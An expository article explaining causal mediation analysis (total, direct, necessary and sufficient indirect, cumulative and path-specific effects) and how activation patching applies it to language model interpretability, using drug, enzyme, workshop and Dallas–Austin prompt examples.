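# Necessary indirect effects and path-specific effects: measuring how a model's behaviour flows through intermediate variables

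## Mediators, interventions and the network as a causal model

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a given intermediate variable. Statisticians, social scientists and epidemiologists developed it to study medical treatments, schooling and discrimination in hiring. Since 2020, researchers have also applied it to language models, where the cause is a change in the model's input text, the outcome is a change in its output, and the intermediate variables are numbers the model computes in between.

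Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas", the completion becomes "Sacramento". The model may first derive the state and then look up its capital, or it may have memorised a link between the two cities during training and not use the state at all.

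Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step. They found groups of internal features (learned units that often correspond to a recognisable concept) for Texas on the Dallas prompt and for California on the Oakland prompt. When they reran the Dallas prompt with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones switched on, the model answered "Sacramento". The state features can therefore change the answer. But the same analysis found a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the swap doesn't show how much of the ordinary difference between the prompts' answers passes through the state features and how much bypasses them. Posing that question precisely requires an exact definition of what it means for an effect to pass through a feature.

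### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Behind the arrows stand structural equations, one per variable, each of which computes that variable from those with arrows into it. Variables whose values come from outside the model are exogenous, and those that the equations determine are endogenous. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, apply this scheme to neural networks: the input is exogenous, while the output and all the internal values, or activations, are endogenous. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) has a very small example, a network of three equations:

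H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

Here X is the input, H1 and H2 are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. The graph is a chain, X → H1 → H2 → Y.

An intervention, usually written do(H1 = h), replaces the equation for one variable, H1, with a chosen value, h. This removes the arrows into H1 from the graph. Downstream variables then follow their own equations, and upstream variables stay the same. Intervening differs from observing. For example, people who happen to take aspirin may differ from other people in many ways, but an experimenter who assigns the dose breaks the link between the dose and those differences.

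A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case under some intervention. "Would this patient have recovered without the drug?" is a counterfactual question, and the average recovery rate in a trial does not answer it. To answer it in a structural model, we keep the case's exogenous values, make the intervention and recompute the other variables.

A mediator is a variable that the cause affects and that in turn affects the outcome. H1 and H2 both mediate between X and Y, and in the Dallas example the state features are the candidate mediator. In what follows x0 stands for the baseline input, x1 for the changed input and M for the mediator. The total effect needs no mediator at all. It is the whole change in the outcome when the input goes from x0 to x1:

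TE = Y(x1) − Y(x0)

Across many cases, the total effect is the average of this difference. An ordinary randomised experiment measures it, and Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls it the easiest causal quantity to interpret, define and estimate.

### Holding a mediator at its old value

Pearl's running example is a drug that acts on a disease and also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Suppose the manufacturer is considering a version that causes no headaches, and wants to know whether it would still help.

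The quantity of interest is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug and as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Under the new version of the drug, each patient would keep taking their usual aspirin and lose only the extra that the drug's headaches had prompted. Studying the drug while giving everybody the same dose of aspirin, or none, answers a different question, because people also take aspirin for reasons unrelated to the drug, and in different amounts.

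This needs two steps of imagination. Picture the patient without the drug and note the aspirin intake, which is M(x0). Now picture the same patient with the drug, but with the intake set to the amount just noted. The resulting outcome is

Y(x1, M(x0))

A nested counterfactual is one counterfactual inside another. In the notation, the term before the comma is the input that reaches the outcome by every route except through M, and the term after the comma is the value of M.

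Setting M to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing, so Y(x1, M(x1)) equals Y(x1). The total effect is therefore Y(x1, M(x1)) − Y(x0, M(x0)), where the input and the mediator both change. The necessary indirect effect is the part of the total effect that is lost when the input changes but the mediator keeps its original value, as in Y(x1, M(x0)). The sufficient indirect effect instead uses Y(x0, M(x1)), where only the mediator changes.

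Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin. Write recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0. Then Y(x0) = 0 and Y(x1) = 1, so the total effect is 1. Without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, so giving the drug while holding aspirin at that level gives Y(x1, M(x0)) = 0, and the entire benefit is lost. But an experimenter who gave the patient a fixed dose of aspirin in both conditions would see the drug work. Both results are correct, and they differ because they hold aspirin at different levels. The manufacturer needs the first, which uses the amount of aspirin the patient would have taken without the drug.

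Let x0 be the Dallas prompt and x1 the Oakland prompt. Y(x1, M(x0)) is the output when the prompt contains "Oakland" but the state features keep the values they had for "Dallas". If the output were "Austin", the change to "Sacramento" would require those features to change. If it were still "Sacramento", other routes would have been enough to produce it. Lindsey and colleagues did the reverse swap, using the Dallas prompt with California features, but they chose the feature strengths themselves instead of using the exact values from the Oakland run. Their experiment therefore resembles Y(x0, M(x1)) but does not measure it.

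### Why a network suits this analysis

Nobody can observe the nested quantity for a patient, because learning how much aspirin the patient takes without the drug requires withholding the drug, and seeing the outcome with the drug requires giving it. A crossover trial puts each participant through both conditions at different times. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, because it randomises only the exposure and not the intermediate variable.

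A researcher can run the same network several times. The researcher records Y(x0) and M(x0) from a run on x0, and Y(x1) from a run on x1. In another run on x1, the researcher overwrites M with M(x0) when the computation reaches M, then lets the rest proceed. The output is the exact value of Y(x1, M(x0)) for that pair of inputs, so no estimation is needed. The overwriting step is called activation patching.

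The "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that no one can observe the same unit under two different treatments. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this problem does not arise with neural networks, because a researcher can run the model on the same sentence under any intervention. McGrath and colleagues call the situation almost the opposite of most causal analysis, because the causal model is known with certainty down to the last parameter, every variable can be inspected at once, and long chains of interventions take little time. An ordinary network also has no hidden noise, since a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation. Systems that draw random numbers fit the same scheme if the draws count as extra exogenous inputs.

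We can know a model's equations without understanding them. A large model has billions of unlabelled parameters, and the theory doesn't specify which group of numbers should count as the mediator. McGrath and colleagues used whole layers, which they thought were probably too coarse. The features in the Dallas study are finer, but they come from a second, more readable model trained to imitate parts of the original, which it does imperfectly. Its builders reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even an exact measurement may be of little use if the mediator is badly chosen.

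The choice of inputs matters as much. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". Patching between these two locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Pairing the first prompt with its Italian translation would instead locate the parts that track the language, and might miss factual recall because the fact is the same in both. Every effect is measured for a particular change of input, from x0 to x1, so a component that responds the same way to both inputs will show no effect, however much the model depends on it.

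### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in terms of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each token position. It starts as the token's own vector, and each layer adds something to it. If z(l) is the stream after layer l, then

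z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m(l) that of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

Each attention head takes information from the stream at earlier positions and adds a transformed version of it at the current one. The heads in a layer work in parallel. Without attention heads, the model could not use "Dallas" when predicting the token after "is". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which researchers have tested many of these methods, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. An MLP is a block of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

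Suppose a researcher runs x1 and, after some layer, replaces the whole residual stream at every position with the values from x0. The later layers receive no other input, so the output must be Y(x0), as in the three-equation chain. If the researcher instead replaces only one head's output, the other terms in the residual stream's sum still carry the signal from x1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream gives every head and neuron a bypass.

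The outcome Y has to be a single number, and the common choice is the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define it as the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival, for instance "Paris" minus "Rome" after a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. For the city prompts it would be

Y = logit(Sacramento) − logit(Austin)

which should be negative for Dallas and positive for Oakland. Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, and the constant of proportionality cancels when one probability is divided by another. The logit difference is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and a rise of 1 multiplies that ratio by about 2.7.

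In an invented example, let Y(x0) = −4 and Y(x1) = 5, so the total effect is 9. If holding the state features at their Dallas values gives Y(x1, M(x0)) = −1, the effect falls by 6, to 3.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because measuring probability can miss components that push against that answer. Another advantage is that direct contributions to a logit difference add up, unlike contributions to a probability, because the logits are a linear function of what the components add to the stream, apart from a rescaling step just before the unembedding. Studies usually call x1 the "clean" prompt and x0 the "corrupted" one, and many rescale the result so that 0 stands for corrupted performance and 1 for clean.

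### From path coefficients to language models

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced path analysis around 1921, in work on heredity in guinea pigs, and social scientists began using it in the 1960s. Path analysis puts a coefficient on each arrow and assumes that effects are linear. With M = aX and Y = cX + bM, substitution gives Y = (c + ab)X. A one-unit change in X therefore has a total effect of c + ab on Y, of which c is direct and ab passes through M. This split does not depend on the value of M.

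This breaks down outside linear models. Pearl's aspirin patient has the equations M = X and Y = X × M, so the direct arrow has no single coefficient. The drug's direct effect is 0 when M is 0 and 1 when M is 1. Pearl's later guide, *The Mediation Formula* (2011), recounts how attempts to extend linear methods to such cases gave distorted results. Robins and Greenland had addressed the problem in 1992 with what they called a "pure" effect, in which the mediator stays at the level it would have had without the exposure. They also showed that statistical adjustment for the intermediate variable, the most common method at the time, can be biased.

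Pearl gave the idea its nested form in 2001, under the name "natural" effects, and extended it to effects along any chosen set of paths. The indirect effect had been harder to define than the direct one. Holding the mediators fixed isolates the direct arrow, but no variable can be held fixed to block that arrow and leave the mediators free. In a book published the year before, Pearl had dismissed the concept as having no operational meaning. The nested counterfactual solves this problem by letting different routes receive different values of the cause. Pearl's example is a rule that forbids employers from asking applicants their gender. If the employer has no other way to infer it, the rule cuts the direct route, and any remaining difference in hiring must come through qualifications.

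Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators, in a study of which pronouns models prefer after prompts such as "The nurse said that". They saw problems with the two usual approaches. Probing, which trains a small classifier to predict some property from a model's activations, can detect information that the model doesn't use. Behavioural tests examine only outputs and seldom link them to anything inside the model. Mediation analysis intervenes on an internal component and measures the effect on the output. In 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues described activation patching and its descendants as the field's de facto standard for causal attribution. They also found that two common ways of patching, which many researchers had treated as interchangeable, measure different effects and can rank the same attention heads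 very differently.

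## Choosing between the necessary and the sufficient indirect effect

Saying that a mediator carries an effect can mean that the effect would shrink if the mediator stopped responding to the input, or that the mediator's response would produce the effect by itself. The necessary indirect effect measures the first, and the sufficient indirect effect measures the second. The two measures are equal in a linear model, but in a nonlinear model, such as a neural network, one claim can be true and the other false.

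### Definitions

All the effects are differences between the four outputs Y(x0), Y(x1), Y(x1, M(x0)) and Y(x0, M(x1)):

DE = Y(x1, M(x0)) − Y(x0)

Necessary indirect effect = TE − DE = Y(x1) − Y(x1, M(x0))

Sufficient indirect effect = Y(x0, M(x1)) − Y(x0)

Interaction = necessary − sufficient

Like the total effect, each becomes an average over many cases.

The invented example with the city prompts had Y(x0) = −4 for Dallas, Y(x1) = 5 for Oakland and Y(x1, M(x0)) = −1. Suppose the Dallas prompt with the state features from the Oakland run gives Y(x0, M(x1)) = −2. Then the direct effect is 3, the necessary indirect effect is 6, the sufficient indirect effect is 2 and the interaction is 4. Keeping the state features at their Dallas values in the Oakland run would remove two thirds of the total effect of 9, but changing only those features in the Dallas run produces less than a quarter of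 it.

The interaction adds 4 points to the output only when both the mediator and the other routes have changed, so the effect of whichever we change last includes those points. If we change the other routes first, the output rises by 3, and changing the mediator then adds 6. If we change the mediator first, the output rises by 2, and changing the other routes then adds 7.

In an example from Pearl's 2001 paper, a firm makes a decision and a competitor reacts to it. If the firm is thinking of concealing the decision, it needs the direct effect, because the decision would go ahead without the reaction. If the firm is instead thinking of bluffing, by letting the competitor believe in the decision while secretly telling its own staff to ignore it, the sufficient indirect effect predicts the result. The necessary indirect effect is the difference the competitor's reaction makes once the firm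 has really made the decision.

A "direct" effect is any effect that doesn't go through M. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) gives the example of a vaccine, with a particular antibody state as the mediator and infection as the outcome. The vaccine's direct effect may include effects through other parts of the immune system, so it doesn't isolate a single mechanism.

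### Names in the literature

"Necessary indirect effect" does not appear to be an established term. It follows Pearl's *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014), which describes TE − DE as the necessary component of mediation and the effect of the mediator alone as the sufficient one. TE − DE is usually called the total indirect effect, though the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls it the "natural indirect effect". The word "pure" comes from Robins and Greenland, and Pearl's 2011 guide credits the "total" names to later papers by Robins and by Hafeman and Schwartz.

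| Quantity | Name used here | Robins and Greenland; Robins | Pearl | VanderWeele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(x1, M(x0)) − Y(x0) | Direct effect | Pure direct effect | Natural direct effect | Natural direct effect |
| Y(x1) − Y(x1, M(x0)) | Necessary indirect effect | Total indirect effect | TE − DE | Natural indirect effect |
| Y(x0, M(x1)) − Y(x0) | Sufficient indirect effect | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect | Not part of this decomposition |

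"Natural indirect effect" can mean either effect, so readers have to check the formula. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) uses one name for both and tells them apart with an index, NIE_z, where z is the treatment that the other routes receive. NIE_0 is the sufficient effect and NIE_1 is the necessary effect. The 2026 vaccine paper calls the sufficient effect the "pure natural indirect effect", which is unambiguous.

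Under VanderWeele's convention, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. Pearl objects that this makes the indirect effect redundant, because TE and DE already determine it, and that it doesn't describe the same change of input as the other two. The second objection relies on an identity that relates the necessary effect to the reverse change, from x1 to x0. But the necessary effect can also be understood in terms of the forward change, as the part of the total effect that would disappear if the mediator didn't respond, and Pearl uses it in that sense.

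### The drug and the enzyme

In a numerical example from Pearl's guide, a drug stimulates an enzyme, and the question is whether the drug cures patients by way of the enzyme. The invented trial has these cure rates:

| | Enzyme present | Enzyme absent |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 40% |
| No drug | 30% | 20% |

The enzyme is present in 75% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. If nothing unmeasured influences both the enzyme and recovery, the four average outcomes follow by weighting the cure rates:

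Y(x0) = 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.24

Y(x1) = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70

Y(x1, M(x0)) = 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.56

Y(x0, M(x1)) = 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.275

The total effect is 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46. (Pearl's printed sum has 0.10 instead of 0.60, the share of untreated patients without the enzyme, but the result is right.) The direct effect is 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32. The necessary indirect effect is 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14, or 30.4% of the total, and the sufficient indirect effect is 0.275 − 0.24 = 0.035, or about 7%. The interaction is 0.105, three times as large as the sufficient effect.

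The 0.035 is the relevant figure for a company that hopes to replace the drug with another stimulant of the enzyme. The substitute would raise the cure rate by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with 46 for the drug. But if a company reformulated the drug so that it no longer stimulated the enzyme, the cure rate would fall by 14 points. Pearl concludes that the enzyme acts more as a catalyst for the drug than as a cure on its own.

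The direct effect also depends on the enzyme. The drug adds 20 points to the cure rate where the enzyme is absent and 50 where it is present. The direct effect of 32 points is the average of the two, weighted by how common the enzyme is without the drug: 0.60 × 20 + 0.40 × 50.

Pearl's 2014 article reuses the numbers for a school programme that improves exam results and also leads students to do more homework. A critic might say that the programme works only by encouraging homework, which a school could do more cheaply. The sufficient effect is evidence against this claim, since the extra homework without the programme would produce about 7% of the gain. But homework still matters, because 30.4% of the gain depends on the programme's ability to increase it.

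These percentages are shares of the total effect, which is the 46 percentage points that the drug adds to the recovery rate. Pearl's guide describes the 30.4% as a share of "those recovered", which is too broad because 24% of patients would have recovered without the drug.

### Reversing the change

Let the input now go back from x1 to x0. The baseline is x1, so the sufficient indirect effect of this reverse change keeps the input at x1 and moves only the mediator:

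Sufficient effect of x1 → x0 = Y(x1, M(x0)) − Y(x1)

This is the necessary indirect effect of x0 → x1 with its sign changed. Substituting it into TE = DE + necessary gives the identity that Pearl proved in 2001:

TE(x0 → x1) = DE(x0 → x1) − sufficient effect(x1 → x0)

In the enzyme example, the reverse change starts from treated patients, 70% of whom recover. Returning only the enzyme to its untreated level lowers the recovery rate to 56%, a change of −0.14.

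Two researchers studying the same component on the same pair of prompts can thus report different indirect effects because one started from the clean prompt and the other from the corrupted one. Neither is wrong, but a reader can't compare their numbers without knowing which input the rest of the network received.

### When the two effects coincide

In the linear model M = aX, Y = cX + bM, raising X from 0 to 1 changes Y by ab through M, whatever value X has in the cX term. The necessary and sufficient indirect effects therefore both equal ab. They are also equal whenever Y is the sum of a function of X and a function of M, even if both functions are curved, because the change in M then has the same effect on Y at x0 and x1, and the interaction is zero.

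Now add a product term, and let the mediator have a value k at baseline:

M = k + aX, Y = cX + bM + dXM

For the change from 0 to 1, the effects are

DE = c + dk

Sufficient = ab

Necessary = ab + ad

Interaction = ad

The interaction is the product of how strongly the input moves the mediator (a) and how strongly the two reinforce each other (d). The enzyme example has this form, with k = 0.40, a = 0.35, b = 0.10, c = 0.20 and d = 0.30, so the interaction is 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105. Even if c were 0, the direct effect would be dk. Pearl concludes that we learn little from estimating individual coefficients until we work out how they combine.

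Suppose each route is off under x0 and on under x1. In the extreme cases, the outcome follows either an AND rule, which gives Y = 1 only if both routes are on, or an OR rule, which gives Y = 1 if at least one route is on.

| Rule | TE | DE | Sufficient | Necessary | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The aspirin patient, who recovers only with both the drug and the aspirin, is an AND case. In an OR case, either route is enough, so neither is needed. A model that both derived the state and stored the link between the cities might be an OR case. Measuring only the necessary effect would then give zero for the state features, although they can produce the answer on their own. An effect of zero on one measure therefore doesn't prove that the mediator plays no part.

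### The threshold model and the choice of scale

Most systems lie between AND and OR, and the same system can move from one towards the other. Pearl shows this with a model in which Y is 1 when a score passes a threshold. The probability that it does so is

P(Y = 1) = L(g + 0.5X + 0.5M), where L(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The mediator is 0.5X, with negligible noise, so a change in X from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the score directly and 0.25 through M. The constant g sets how close the score is to the threshold at the start. Pearl's formulas give these values for a low and a high starting point:

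| g | TE | DE | Sufficient | Necessary | Sufficient share of TE | Necessary share of TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 28% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 40% | 27% |

At g = −2 the score usually falls well short of the threshold, and each push makes the other more likely to carry it over, as in an AND rule. At g = 2 most cases pass without a push. Many of the rest need only a small one, which either route can supply, as in an OR rule. The shares are equal at g = −0.375, where each is about a third. The conventional logistic regression calculation would give a third at every g, because it divides the coefficient product (0.25) by the sum (0.75) and doesn't use g.

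The interaction in this model arises only because we measure a probability. The log-odds of Y, log(P(Y=1)/P(Y=0)), is g + 0.5X + 0.5M. On that scale the direct effect is 0.5 and both indirect effects are 0.25, whatever g is. The logit difference is a scale of the same kind, so using it can remove interaction created by the final conversion to probabilities, but not interaction from an AND or OR that the network computes earlier.

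In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave six models 164 sentence pairs of each of two kinds and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, but "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" is ambiguous, because they may have pushed it only together. Five of the models accepted the inference for every ambiguous pair, and the sixth rejected it in under 1% of cases. Judged by the answers alone, changing the verb had almost no effect, because it rarely moved a model across the threshold from accepting the inference to rejecting it.

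They therefore measured the log of the ratio between the odds of rejection for the two kinds of verb. This showed that models with more parameters or a larger vocabulary did respond to the difference. They also redefined the direct and indirect effects so that the two would sum to the total. Even on a logarithmic scale, the two effects sum to the total only if the routes do not interact on that scale, or if the definitions pair the effect of changing one route alone with the effect of changing the other after the first has changed, as DE and the necessary effect do.

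### Matching the effect to a decision

Pearl's 2011 guide contradicts itself on which measure suits which policy. Its discussion of linear and logistic models assigns TE − DE to policies that try to prevent an outcome by acting on the mediating path, but a later passage comparing the method with older ones assigns it to policies that modify the direct path.

The definitions show that the earlier passage is correct. If a policy stops the mediator from responding, the outcome changes from Y(x1) to Y(x1, M(x0)), a reduction of TE − DE, which is the necessary indirect effect. If a policy instead blocks the direct path, the outcome changes from Y(x1) to Y(x0, M(x1)), a reduction of TE minus the sufficient indirect effect. Pearl applies this to racial disparity in earnings. Programmes for equal education could reduce the disparity by at most TE − DE, and ending discrimination by employers could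 reduce it by at most TE minus the sufficient indirect effect.

Pearl calls TE − DE the highest preventive effect of any manipulation of the mediating path. This holds if the manipulation only weakens the mediator's response to the input, but someone who can set the mediator to any value may prevent more. In the enzyme example, undoing the drug's stimulation of the enzyme lowers the cure rate from 70% to 56%, but removing the enzyme from every treated patient would lower it to 40%. The additional 16 points are not part of the drug's effect through the enzyme, because they come from removing enzyme that patients would have had without the drug.

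The sufficient effect is the relevant one for someone who wants to bring about the outcome by changing only the mediator. The OR rule shows that a positive sufficient effect doesn't mean suppressing the mediator would prevent the outcome. The aspirin patient shows that stimulating the mediator may not help even when the necessary effect is large.

### Averages and individual cases

An average necessary effect of 0.14 could mean that 14% of patients recovered on the drug only because their enzyme responded and that the response prevented no one from recovering, or that 20% recovered only because of the response while it prevented another 6% from recovering. No amount of data on averages can distinguish these cases without a further assumption.

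*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) defines an individual as having an indirect effect if moving the mediator from M(x0) to M(x1) changes the outcome under at least one of the two treatments. The aspirin patient qualifies, because the change in aspirin affects the outcome with the drug, though not without it. An individual may not qualify even if the treatment affects the mediator and the mediator affects the outcome. For example, a drug might raise a hormone from 1 to 2 in a patient whose disease responds only to levels above 5, so the drug has no effect through the hormone. If nobody has an indirect effect, a sound average measure should be zero, but the average can also be zero because individual effects cancel.

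*Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (Kawakami and Tian, 2025) uses probabilities of individual outcomes. The simplest case has a yes-or-no outcome and starts with the people for whom the treatment makes the difference, those with Y(x0) = 0 and Y(x1) = 1. This group is then divided by whether changing the mediator alone would change the outcome. People with Y(x0, M(x1)) = 1 count towards the "natural indirect" probability, and those with Y(x0, M(x1)) = 0 count towards the "natural direct" one. The two probabilities add up to the total probability for the group, and neither can be negative. Shares of an average effect can be negative, because direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs.

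This division concerns sufficiency. The aspirin patient falls in the "direct" group, since aspirin without the drug does nothing, even though mediation was necessary for the recovery. To find the probability that mediation was necessary, we have to ask what would have happened with the treatment but without the mediator's response:

P( Y(x1, M(x0)) = 0, given Y(x0) = 0 and Y(x1) = 1 )

Kawakami and Tian report a closely related probability from Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2024), again under the label "direct". In the enzyme example, this probability is 30.4% if neither the drug's direct action nor the enzyme's response to the drug ever prevents a recovery. This assumption, called monotonicity, rules out the 6% in the example above, so the average can be read as a proportion of people.

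They applied their method to a randomised trial with 899 unemployed people. The treatment group attended job-search workshops, and the control group received a booklet of tips. The mediator was confidence in one's ability to search for a job, and the outcome was whether a score for depressive symptoms passed a threshold. The outcome depended on the workshops for an estimated 23.8% of people, with a 95% interval from 19.0% to 29.3%. The indirect probability was also 23.8%, and the direct probability was zero.

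The result means that the change in confidence would have been enough for everyone the workshops moved across the threshold. The workshops may still have had other useful effects, as Kawakami and Tian point out, and the original study of the trial had found a significant direct effect. The result also doesn't establish that the change in confidence was necessary, since some of these people may have been OR cases. The estimate assumes monotonicity, which nobody can check person by person. The interval around the zero has no width only because the formula turns negative estimates into zero.

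A researcher studying a deterministic network doesn't need such an assumption and can count the pairs of prompts in which the answer changes only if the mediator responds. Reporting that count, or the full distribution of effects, alongside the average would show whether a moderate average comes from a moderate effect on every prompt or a complete effect on a few.

### Cumulative effects

In *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Kawakami and Tian (2026) propose removing the dependence on a baseline. They object to two features of the standard effects and illustrate both with smoking as the cause, blood pressure as the mediator and heart disease as the outcome.

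Reversing the input change reverses the sign of the total effect but not its size. The direct and necessary indirect effects, however, can change in size. Let M = X and Y = X × M, as in the aspirin patient example. When X increases from 0 to 1, the direct effect is 0 and the necessary indirect effect is 1. When X decreases from 1 to 0, the direct effect is −1 and the necessary indirect effect is 0. If X were smoking, M blood pressure and Y heart damage, all the harm from starting to smoke would count as passing through blood pressure, but none of the benefit from quitting would.

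Total effects also add up over successive steps, and again the parts may not. Let M = X and Y = X² × M:

| Change in X | TE | DE | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The effect of the first step is all direct, but the effect of the two steps together is all mediated.

The remedy is to divide the change in X into very small steps, measure the direct and indirect effects at each step from the current values of X and the mediator, and add up the results. The interaction within a step is a product of two small changes, so it vanishes as the steps shrink. For Y = X × M, both local effects at a point x equal x, and summing them from 0 to 1 gives 0.5 for each. For Y = X² × M, the local direct effect is 2x² and the local indirect effect is x², so two thirds of the total is direct over any of the three intervals. These cumulative effects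 always sum to the total, change sign when the change in X is reversed, and add up across steps.

Kawakami and Tian also consider a simpler repair, the average of the necessary and the sufficient indirect effect, which is 0.0875 in the enzyme example. The average changes sign on reversal, as it should, but it does not always add up over successive steps.

They tried the measures on 224 male smokers from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, with body mass index as the mediator and heart rate as the outcome. For an increase from 20 to 40 cigarettes a day, the sufficient indirect effect was 0.161, the necessary indirect effect was −0.431, and the cumulative indirect effect was −0.062. But the 95% intervals for all three estimates and for the total effect included zero. The data illustrate that estimates of the measures can differ even in sign, but they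 don't establish whether body mass index mediates the effect of smoking on heart rate.

The paradoxes are less troubling than they look. Switching on an AND rule requires both routes but switching it off requires only one, so the rule behaves like an OR when it is switched off. Someone who reports both indirect effects in both directions will find no contradiction. Kawakami and Tian themselves accept that the paradoxes do not invalidate the standard effects as causal quantities.

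Achieving consistency also makes it less clear which intervention the measure corresponds to. When Y = X × M, cutting the mediating path removes the entire effect, while changing the mediator alone produces none of it. The cumulative effect is one half, which matches the result of neither experiment.

The method also requires an input that varies continuously, with outcomes that change smoothly, or at least an input with ordered levels. Cigarettes per day qualify, but no natural scale leads from "Dallas" to "Oakland". A researcher could blend the two words' vectors in gradually changing proportions, but this is only one of many routes between them, and the division into direct and indirect parts could depend on the route chosen.

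## Defining a path and severing it

In the effects defined so far, the whole mediator either responds to the new input or doesn't. This is often too coarse, because one variable can affect the outcome by several routes and a researcher may want to know about only one of them.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) illustrates this with job-search workshops. The confidence participants gain may improve their mental health either by helping them find a job or in some other way. Holding confidence at the level it would have had without the workshops blocks both routes. The result shows how much the change in confidence matters, but not whether it matters because it helps participants find jobs.

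In a transformer, overwriting one attention head's output changes what every later head and MLP receives from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks (an attention block and an MLP in each of 12 layers), and a signal can pass through or skip each one, so there are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, routes through the model, before we count separate heads and token positions.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, point out that claims about paths are strictly more expressive than claims about components. Any set of components can be described as the set of paths that run through it, but when several paths run through the same component, a single one of them can't be described as a set of components.

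### Sending different signals along different arrows

A small invented network shows how the definition works:

W = X, Z = W, Y = X + W + 2Z + 3ZW

When the input X goes from 0 to 1, W and Z also go from 0 to 1, and Y goes from 0 to 7, so the total effect is 7. Three paths lead from X to Y: X → Y (direct), X → W → Y, and X → W → Z → Y.

Suppose we want the effect of X → W → Z → Y alone. We can't isolate it by holding W or Z constant, because both have to change for the signal to get through. Pearl's definition instead changes what each equation receives and leaves the variables free. The procedure has four steps:

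1. Choose the arrows that make up the path or paths of interest.
2. Run the system on x0 and record every variable.
3. Set the input to x1 and evaluate the equations in order, from input to output. Where a variable enters an equation along a chosen arrow, use its newly computed value. Where it enters along any other arrow, use the recorded one.
4. Subtract Y(x0) from the result.

Here the chosen arrows are X → W, W → Z and Z → Y. W receives the new input and becomes 1, and Z also becomes 1. The equation for Y uses the new value of Z but the recorded values of X and W, which are both 0, because the arrows X → Y and W → Y are outside the chosen set. The output is 0 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, and the path-specific effect is 2.

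In symbols, write V* for the value of a variable V in this mixed run. The input is X* = x1, and every other variable follows the rule

V* = f_V(P* for each chosen arrow P → V, P(x0) for every other arrow P → V)

Path-specific effect = Y* − Y(x0)

where f_V is the original equation for V and P stands for any variable with an arrow into it. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, use a compact version of this rule to say which influences of an attribute such as race on a hiring prediction are unfair.

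Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, states the rule in the opposite direction, starting at the outcome. Look at each direct cause of Y. If its arrow is not of interest, give it the value it would have had at baseline. If its arrow is of interest and it is the treatment, give it the new value. If its arrow is of interest and it is an intermediate variable, work out its value by applying the same rule to that variable. For the workshops, the path through re-employment that avoids confidence gives

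Y(x0, L(x0), M(x1, L(x0)))

where L is confidence and M is re-employment. The workshops act only on re-employment, and everything else behaves as if the person had received the control group's booklet of tips.

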